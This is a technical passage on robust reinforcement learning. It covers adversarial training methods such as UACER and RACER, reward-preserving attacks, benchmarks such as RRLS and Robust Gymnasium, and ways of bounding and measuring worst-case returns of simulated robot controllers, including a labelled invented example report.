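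The same team's later method, RACER, restrains the adversary. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that an unrestrained adversary often left a simulated walker low, tilted and almost motionless, where it learned little. They changed the adversary's reward from $-r$ to

$$r_{\mathrm{adv}}=-\big(r+h(s)\big),$$

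where $h(s)$ is positive in risky states, for example when the robot's torso is too low. RACER also penalises disagreement between the agent's two critics, because SAC uses the lower of their estimates and a large disagreement makes it too pessimistic.

Because the penalty depends on the state and not on the force of the push, it can change the adversary's goal as well as restrain it. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step upright and 0 after a fall, and $h$ is 0 while the robot stands and 1.5 after it falls. The adversary then gets −1 per step while the robot stands and −1.5 once it has fallen, so it earns more by keeping the robot upright. An adversary with this reward no longer searches for the agent's lowest return. It may still be useful for training, but the return it finds does not measure the worst case.

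In both papers, the adversary applied forces to the robot's body, so these results concern perturbed dynamics. The table gives the mean return over five runs against a new adversary trained after the agent's training ended. CAT and QARL are curriculum methods that make the adversary stronger during training. CAT follows a hand-made schedule, while QARL makes the adversary's choices less random by lowering a temperature parameter. UACER and RACER build on QARL.

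| Method | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|
| UACER | 342.0 ± 8.5 | 312.6 ± 30.4 |
| RACER | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 310.1 ± 27.0 |
| QARL | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 292.9 ± 42.1 |
| RARL | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 268.1 ± 52.0 |
| CAT | 229.1 ± 23.9 | 192.5 ± 14.1 |

UACER's lead on Walker-Run is convincing, but the differences between the top three methods on Cheetah-Run are small compared with the spread. The RACER paper doesn't compare RACER with UACER, which had the higher return on both shared tasks. The two papers give identical figures for the three older methods, but one reports the spread as a standard error and the other as a standard deviation. With five runs, the standard deviation is 2.2 times the standard error.

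UACER's performance also dropped less during training. On Walker-Run, its average drop between successive tests was 1.7%, compared with 4.5% for QARL. On Cheetah-Run, UACER's average drop was 7.7%, larger than the 4.5% for plain SAC trained without an adversary.

### Attacks that leave something to learn

RACER's designers have to say in advance which states are risky. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* proposes a more general limit, based on what the agent could still achieve. Let $Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a)$ be the best return possible after action $a$ in state $s$ without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the best return possible under the strongest attack. An attack $\xi$ is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if

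$$Q_\xi(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q_\xi$ is the best return possible under that attack. If the nominal value is 100, the worst-case value 20 and $\alpha=0.3$, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn 44. The agent in training may earn much less.

The paper illustrates the idea with a narrow bridge. Strong disturbances do little lasting harm in open terrain, but on the bridge they can make crossing impossible. The agent can learn from attacks near the bridge to take a detour if there is one, but it can learn nothing from them if the bridge is the only route.

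Suppose a bridge is worth 100 without an attack and 0 under the strongest one, while a detour is worth 80 without an attack and 60 under the strongest one. With $\alpha=0.3$, the attack can lower the bridge's value to 30 and the detour's to 66, so the agent should take the detour. With $\alpha=0.8$, it can lower them only to 80 and 76, so the agent should take the bridge. The two routes are equally good at $\alpha=0.75$. If there is no detour, the agent can still earn 30 with $\alpha=0.3$, but an unrestricted attack would reduce this to 0.

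The uncertainty set still needs a sensible radius, whatever the choice of $\alpha$. If the set is so large that the strongest attack reduces every action to the same value, the limit shrinks the gap between each action's nominal value and that common value by the same fraction. The actions keep their nominal order, so the agent has no reason to prefer safer routes, though it may still learn to recover from disturbances.

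The evidence on dynamics comes from a small grid with one goal and several cells that end the episode with a reward of −1. With a large Wasserstein-type set, the ordinary robust policy avoided the path to the goal. With $\alpha=0.3$, the agent reached the goal while still allowing for disturbed transitions. This algorithm has weaker guarantees than ordinary robust value iteration, because values between the nominal and worst-case ones generally don't belong to any possible environment.

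The paper's deep reinforcement learning experiments changed only what a simulated half-cheetah observed, leaving changes to dynamics for future work. One part of the attack chose the direction of the change and another chose its size. A critic predicted the return for 40 possible sizes, and the program found the largest size that preserved enough of the return. It then drew the actual size at random, mostly below that limit, so that the critic would also learn about other sizes.

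After 30 million training steps with three random seeds, agents trained with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across a wide range of attack strengths, and $\alpha=0.6$ was best. Agents trained at a single strength were robust mainly at that strength. Agents trained with strengths drawn uniformly at random were robust to a wider range, but they earned less reward than the $\alpha=0.6$ agent both with and without attacks. The result supports adapting an attack to the agent's situation, but it is little evidence of whether the same method would prepare a robot for a mass different from the one used in training.

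### Signs that training has failed

A low return can mean that the adversary is strong or that the agent never learned the task. In the UACER experiments, CAT agents scored 0 in all five runs of a cart-and-pole task that gives a reward only near the goal, which fits either explanation. RARL agents scored 107 ± 183 on the same task. A spread larger than the mean suggests that some runs succeeded and others failed completely.

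A high return can also mean either that the agent is robust or that its adversary is too weak or too familiar. Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs. Agents trained against one adversary did well against their own but badly against those from other runs, while agents trained against three still did well after the swap. An adversary can also weaken unnoticed. In the reward-preserving method, if the critic no longer matches the current policy, the attacks can shrink to nothing or grow to their maximum size, and the agent may then lose the robustness it had gained.

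| Sign | Possible causes | Check during training |
|---|---|---|
| The return collapses and stays low | The attack makes the task impossible, or the agent has lost its skills | Train a fresh agent against the frozen adversary and see whether it can learn |
| The return swings from round to round | Best replies are cycling, or the inner loop is inaccurate | Measure the return after both phases, and test the agent against stored older adversaries |
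| The adversary stops lowering the return | The agent is robust, or the adversary is stuck | Restart the adversary from several sets of random weights |
| The agent does well only against its own adversary | The agent has adapted to one opponent, or that opponent is weak | Exchange adversaries between training runs |

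## Measuring how strong the adversary is

An adversary that lowers an agent's return from 100 to 80 may have come close to the worst case or missed it by 40 points. A flat training curve doesn't show which is true. In the work on time-constrained agents, the adversaries were checked for convergence, but a converged adversary can still be stuck at a local optimum. A tester learns more by freezing the policy and attacking it in several independent ways.

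### Tests for a frozen policy

A test result may lie above or below the robust value, depending on the uncertainty set. For example, the simulator parameters might form a box containing all masses from 1 to 3 kg and all rod lengths from 0.8 to 1.2 m. With the fixed set, the adversary picks one point in the box for the whole episode. The changing set lets it pick a new point at every step, so the robust value is the same or lower.

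| Test | Bound on the robust value, fixed set | Bound on the robust value, changing set |
|---|---|---|
| Average return over a parameter sweep | Upper, usually loose | Upper, looser still |
| Lowest return on a parameter grid | Upper | Upper |
| Black-box search for the worst parameters | Upper | Upper |
| New adversary that outputs one constant | Upper | Upper |
| New adversary that sees the state and resets the parameters at every step | None | Upper |
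| New adversary that pushes on the body | None | None |
| Exact robust Bellman calculation over a rectangular set that contains the box | Lower | Lower |

None of these bounds includes sampling error. The lowest result from several adversary classes is the best upper bound on the robust value, if every adversary stays inside the set. An adversary that pushes on the body gives a bound only for a set that allows those pushes.

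A black-box search runs the simulator at some parameter values, records the return and uses the results to choose which values to try next, without computing gradients. It can handle more parameters than a grid search, but it can fail, as CMA-ES apparently did on some of the tasks that Zouitine and colleagues used to test IWOCS.

*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) treats an unknown constant as an adversary that doesn't see the state, so it stays inside the fixed set.

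Lower bounds are scarce because they require a calculation that covers every kernel in the set. The KL dual that Kim and Sreenath use can give a lower bound for a KL set. That bound applies to the box only if the KL set contains every kernel in the box, and no KL set around the nominal kernel does when the simulator is deterministic.

### How fine a grid has to be

Testing every combination of ten values per parameter requires 1,000 environments for three parameters and ten million for seven. Running five episodes of 1,000 steps in each environment takes 5 million steps for three parameters and 50 billion for seven. At 10,000 simulated steps per second, that is about eight minutes and 58 days, respectively.

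The worst parameters may lie between grid points. Suppose the tester rescales each of $d$ parameters to run from 0 to 1 and places $n$ evenly spaced values on each, including both ends. Neighbouring values are $1/(n-1)$ apart, so every point in the cube is within $1/(2(n-1))$ of a grid point in each coordinate. If the return is $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $K$ per unit of straight-line distance, then

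$$\min_{\text{grid}}R-\min_{\text{cube}}R\ \le\ K\,\frac{\sqrt d}{2(n-1)} .$$

For three parameters with ten values each, the right-hand side is $(\sqrt3/18)K\approx0.096K$. For seven parameters, it is about $0.147K$. Subtracting the right-hand side from the grid minimum gives a lower bound on the robust value for the fixed set.

The lower bound is only as reliable as the value used for $K$. Legged robots tend to fall abruptly once friction or mass passes some threshold. If the return drops from 3,000 to 500 over a tenth of one parameter's range, $K$ is at least 25,000 and the possible error is about 2,400. Estimating $K$ from the slopes between grid points can also give too low a value, because the return may drop more steeply somewhere between those points.

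Noise has the opposite effect, making the grid minimum too low, as it does when a tester reports the lowest of several adversaries' scores. If single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 200 and the policy is equally good at all 1,000 points, the lowest five-episode average will typically be about 290 below the true mean return. The tester should therefore report the score from a second run at the apparent worst point.

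### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

For years, researchers chose their own parameter ranges, which made results hard to compare. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) proposed a common set of tests, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite. It has six tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, most with sets of one, two or three uncertain parameters. The table lists the largest set for each task, with the simulator's standard values in brackets.

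| Task | Uncertain parameters |
|---|---|
| Ant | Torso mass 0.1–3 (0.33), front left leg mass 0.01–3 (0.04), front right leg mass 0.01–3 (0.06) |
| Half-cheetah | Friction 0.1–4 (0.4), torso mass 0.1–7 (6.36), back thigh mass 0.1–3 (1.53) |
| Hopper | Friction 0.1–3 (1.00), torso mass 0.1–3 (3.53), thigh mass 0.1–4 (3.93) |
| Humanoid standing up | Torso mass 0.1–16 (8.32), right foot mass 0.1–5 (1.77), left thigh mass 0.1–8 (4.53) |
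| Inverted pendulum | Pole mass 1–31 (4.90), cart mass 1–11 (9.42) |
| Walker | Friction 0.1–4 (0.7), torso mass 0.1–5 (3.53), thigh mass 0.1–6 (3.93) |

These ranges are much wider than ordinary measurement error. One leg of the ant can have 75 times its standard mass. The hopper's standard torso mass lies outside its range, so the nominal kernel isn't in the uncertainty set. A second family of sets follows RARL and lets an adversary apply forces between −3 and 3 in each direction to chosen parts of the body.

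For fixed parameters, the suite generates an evenly spaced grid over the box, and the tester can set the number of values per parameter. The agent runs several episodes at each point, and the tester reports the lowest and the average return. Zouitine and colleagues tested five training methods this way on five of the tasks, with three uncertain parameters, ten agents per method and five million training steps per agent. The table gives the mean over the ten agents on two robots. NR-MDP, a method from Tessler and colleagues, trains the agent against noise added to its actions.

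| Method | Ant, worst | Ant, average | Hopper, worst | Hopper, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 2,323 | 5,577 | 274 | 1,193 |
| Domain randomisation | 20 | 7,501 | 245 | 1,688 |
| RARL | 960 | 4,651 | 170 | 276 |
| TD3, no robust training | −124 | 2,600 | 69 | 733 |
| NR-MDP | −745 | 4,198 | 6 | 340 |

On the ant, domain randomisation had the highest average return but almost no return at the worst point. Scores are usually rescaled so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1, which hides how much M2TD3's gain over TD3 varies between tasks. The gain is about 2,450 on the ant but only 204 on the hopper, where the M2TD3 agents still lost more than three quarters of their average return at the worst point.

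Worst-case returns also vary widely between agents. On the walker, M2TD3's worst-case return averaged 2,214 over the ten agents, with a standard deviation of 1,330, so an engineer who deploys one of them needs that agent's own worst-case return.

### What constant parameters leave out

A parameter grid tests only values that stay constant throughout an episode. In the earlier task of a swing-up followed by a catch, the robust value is 0.45 if the mass is constant and 0.25 if it can change between the stages, so even the finest grid of constant masses would miss the lower value. If the real disturbance can change during the episode, the tester needs an adversary that reacts to the state.

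Random disturbances are a poor substitute for a learned adversary. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, compared four standard push tests with a learned adversary on a simulated four-legged robot walking over flat ground at 0.4 m/s. The standard tests used a constant random push, random pushes every two seconds, pushes of maximum force in random directions, and a single random impact. None of them made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, which saw the robot's state and could push with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis, made it fall every time.

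With no falls in 1,000 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that random pushes of this kind cause a fall less than 0.3% of the time. This bound is useful if real pushes are random, but it doesn't apply to a well-timed sequence of pushes.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the attack. They first let the adversary push sideways in only one direction and retrained the robot's controller against those pushes. The retrained controller would have looked safe in a test against that adversary, but when they trained a new one that could push both ways, it made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing from the side that the first adversary couldn't use.

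They rewarded the adversary for making the robot fall, not for lowering the controller's return, because a walking controller's reward depends mostly on how well it tracks the commanded speed, and a robot can track badly without falling. A tester has to decide which of the two matters, since the push sequence that causes the most falls may not give the lowest return.

Curi and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents trained with an adversary present. They froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. On the inverted pendulum, two methods, including Vinitsky and colleagues' population method, had learned to keep the pole up against their training adversaries but failed against the new ones. Only Curi and colleagues' own method, RH-UCRL, produced a controller that withstood its new adversary. Because 200 episodes is a small budget, a longer attack might have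 defeated that controller too.

Results against different adversaries aren't comparable. In the RRLS experiments, the hopper trained with NR-MDP earned a return of 3,140 against its own adversary, and the hopper trained with RARL earned 1,040 against its own. Zouitine and colleagues warn against concluding that NR-MDP is better, because the two adversaries had different powers. NR-MDP's return was 6 at the worst point on the parameter grid.

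It therefore makes sense to combine a parameter sweep with a new adversary, as Wu and colleagues did for UACER and RACER.

### Newer benchmarks

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is broader than RRLS and has over 60 tasks. The tester can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment, and can do so at every step, once per episode or at longer intervals. The disturbance can come from random noise, an adversary, a shift in the robot's own parameters or a change in its surroundings.

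The benchmark also separates evaluations where the disturbance is present in both training and testing from those where it is present only in testing. Standard agents lost return faster when it was present only in testing. The published tests of robust methods under changed dynamics, including gravity, wind and body shape, all included the disturbance in training, so they measure how well agents learn under a disturbance rather than how they cope with one that was absent from training.

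One experiment used a large language model as the adversary. Given a description of the task, the current state and the reward, it chose false observations for the ant. PPO's return fell further than it did under uniform noise of the same range, which again suggests that random noise is a weak test.

The most recent benchmark, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), puts 17 robust training methods behind one interface and tests them under 273 configurations of disturbances, including delays and changes in a task's appearance. Robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both performed much worse as the disturbances grew.

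Chen and colleagues also found that the kind of disturbance a method is designed for doesn't reliably predict which disturbances it handles well. A method presented as robust to changed dynamics therefore still needs to be tested on them. *RoAd-RL* (2026) standardises tests over several attack budgets and random seeds, but for attacks on observations rather than dynamics.

All these benchmarks compare agents, whereas AttackBench compares attacks on image classifiers and similar models. It gives every attack the same computing budget and ranks the attacks by how close they come to the best known result. Schott and colleagues note that it doesn't support reinforcement learning and suggest that its principles could inspire an equivalent. Until one exists, a tester can calibrate an adversary on a small task where dynamic programming gives the exact robust value.

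### Agents against 2,328 attackers

Bad settings, such as a poorly chosen learning rate, can make a learned adversary weak. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (September 2026), Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou measured how much this matters by testing each agent against 2,328 learned attackers. Earlier studies had typically used between 30 and about 200. The attackers altered the agent's observations within a fixed limit but did not alter the transitions.

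They used three types of attacker:

- Robust SARSA (RS) learns to estimate the agent's future return and picks observations that lead to actions with a low estimate. There were 432 of these.
- SA-RL is a policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that outputs the false observation directly. There were 600.
- PA-AD is a policy that picks a harmful action, after which a gradient calculation finds an observation that pushes the agent towards it. There were 1,296.

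The search grids contain 144, 200 and 432 combinations of settings, or 776 in all. The figure of 2,328 counts each combination three times, once for each seed.

To see whether good settings transfer, Andam and colleagues ran the 432 PA-AD settings against agents from six training methods and listed the strongest 5% for each, about 22 settings. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. (Two lists of 22 that share four settings have a similarity of 0.1.) The similarities were low, so settings that work well against one agent are often poor against another. A researcher who tunes an attacker on a rival's agent and reuses it on their own will tend to overestimate how robust their agent is.

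The type of attacker matters as well. The table gives the lowest return that each type achieved for five of the agents.

| Robot and training method | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| Half-cheetah, WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| Hopper, PA-ATLA | 3,106 | 615 | 772 | 856 |
| Walker, PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
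| Walker, Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

With 600 SA-RL attackers alone, a tester would have put the PA-ATLA walker's worst-case return at 4,701, but RS reduced it to 1,624. On the Advis walker, SA-RL was the strongest attack. Advis, which is Andam and colleagues' own method, had the highest worst-case return on all three robots.

Two details of the study may make the agents look somewhat better than they are. Andam and colleagues chose each method's training settings partly by results against the same attackers they used in the final test. They also report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of episodes. A policy that earns 5,000 in 80% of episodes and 0 in the rest has an ordinary mean of 4,000 but an interquartile mean of 5,000. The reported minimum can therefore be higher than the expected return under that attack.

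The returns under observation adversaries don't carry over to transition adversaries, because a false observation and a heavier torso are different threats. But transition adversaries are probably also hard to tune, since they too are networks trained against a frozen policy, often with the same algorithm, PPO, and the same kinds of settings. An adversary that chooses two forces may be easier to train than one that must output a whole false observation, so its results could depend less on the settings. Nobody seems to have run a study of this size on transition adversaries.

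### How many settings to try

Suppose a tester draws attacker settings at random. Each draw has a 5% chance of being among the strongest 5% for the agent in question, so the chance that at least one of $m$ draws is among them is

$$1-0.95^m .$$

If a tester draws n adversary configurations independently at random, the chance that at least one is among the strongest 5% is 1 − 0.95^n. This is about 51% for 14 draws and about 95% for 59. The chance doesn't depend on how many parameters the tester varies, so random search suits adversaries with many parameters. The tester has to make new draws for each agent because the strongest configurations differ between agents.

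Andam and colleagues tried random search with 7, 14, 28 and 56 RS settings against PA-ATLA agents. More settings brought the results closer to those of the full grid, but no random search found a stronger attack than the grid did. These results fit the probabilities, since 56 draws have a 94% chance of including a setting in the top 5% but only a 32% chance of including one in the top 1/144.

"Among the strongest 5%" is also relative to the ranges the tester searches. If all the learning rates in the range are too high, even the best attacker found may be weak.

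Computing time limits how many attackers an evaluation can use. The full evaluation of six training methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, or roughly 36 CPU-minutes per attacker. At that rate, 59 attackers take about 35 CPU-hours per method.

### Minimum return or CVaR

A tester with hundreds of results per agent has to choose how to summarize them, and the mean and median can be badly misleading. In one comparison of five agents under 432 attacks, the agent that ranked first on both measures lost almost all of its score under some attacks.

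Andam and colleagues recommend either the minimum or the conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is taken here over attackers instead of trajectories, so it is the average return against the strongest fraction $\alpha$ of attackers.

Suppose two agents each face 100 attackers. The first earns 3,000 against 99 of them and 500 against the last, while the second earns 2,000 against all of them. The second agent has the higher minimum, 2,000 compared with 500. But at $\alpha=0.05$, the first agent's CVaR is its mean return against the five attackers that hurt it most, $(500+4\times3{,}000)/5=2{,}500$, which is higher than the second agent's 2,000. The two CVaRs are equal at $\alpha=0.025$, and below that the second agent's is higher. Andam and colleagues saw such a reversal on the walker, where Advis beat a method called SA-Reg for $\alpha$ up to 0.02 and lost to it above that.

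The minimum is the right estimate of a robust value because it is the tightest upper bound. CVaR can't be lower than the minimum, and it also depends on which attackers the tester included. Adding 100 weak attackers, against which the first agent earns 3,000, raises that agent's CVaR from 2,500 to 2,750, though the agent hasn't changed.

CVaR is less sensitive than the minimum to one noisy result, so it is useful for comparing training methods on a fixed list of attackers. The attacker that produced the minimum needs a second run on fresh episodes, as does the worst point on a grid.

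### An invented report with conflicting bounds

The following report is invented. A company has trained a pendulum controller for masses from 1 to 3 kg and rods from 0.8 to 1.2 m. The maximum return is 1,000. The company measured each worst result again on enough new episodes to make sampling error negligible.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard simulator | 940 |
| Lowest return on a 10 × 10 grid | 720 |
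| Black-box search | 700 |
| New adversary that may reset mass and length at every step | 430 |
| Lower bound for changing parameters, from a dual formula with a learned critic | 500 |
| Lower bound for changing parameters, from an exact calculation on a simplified model, with the simplification error subtracted | 350 |

An adversary found a return of 430, so 500 can't be a lower bound on the return over the same set of kernels. The company should first check that the adversary stayed inside the box. If it did, the bound of 500 is wrong, most likely because the critic overestimated the values of next states. Running more attacks couldn't have made the bound valid, since a single permitted kernel with a lower return refutes it.

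That leaves 350 as the lower bound. If the parameters can change at every step, the robust value lies between 350 and 430. If they stay constant, it lies between 350 and 700, and the result of 430 doesn't narrow this range because that adversary varied the parameters.

Suppose the customer requires a return of at least 600. The controller fails if mass and length can change during the episode. If they are constant, these tests don't establish whether it passes, but the grid might. For two parameters with ten values each, the possible error is $\sqrt2/18\approx0.079$ times $K$. If the company can prove that the return changes by at most 1,500 per unit of the rescaled box, the error is at most 118, and the robust value is at least $720-118=602$. If it has only estimated the slope from neighbouring grid points, the controller probably passes, but this isn't guaranteed.

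A customer who requires 300 can accept the controller in either case, and one who requires 750 should reject it in either case.

### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

- Which kernels may the adversary use, and may it change them during the episode?
- Does the set include the error that the engineer actually expects?
- Did the testers freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it, or reuse the one from training?
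- How many types of adversary did they try, with how many settings, and did they tune them for this particular agent?
- Is the reported number a minimum, a CVaR or an average, and over what?
- Did they run the worst case again on fresh episodes?
- Does the result describe one policy or the average of several?
- Is there a lower bound, does it cover the same set, and does any attack contradict it?
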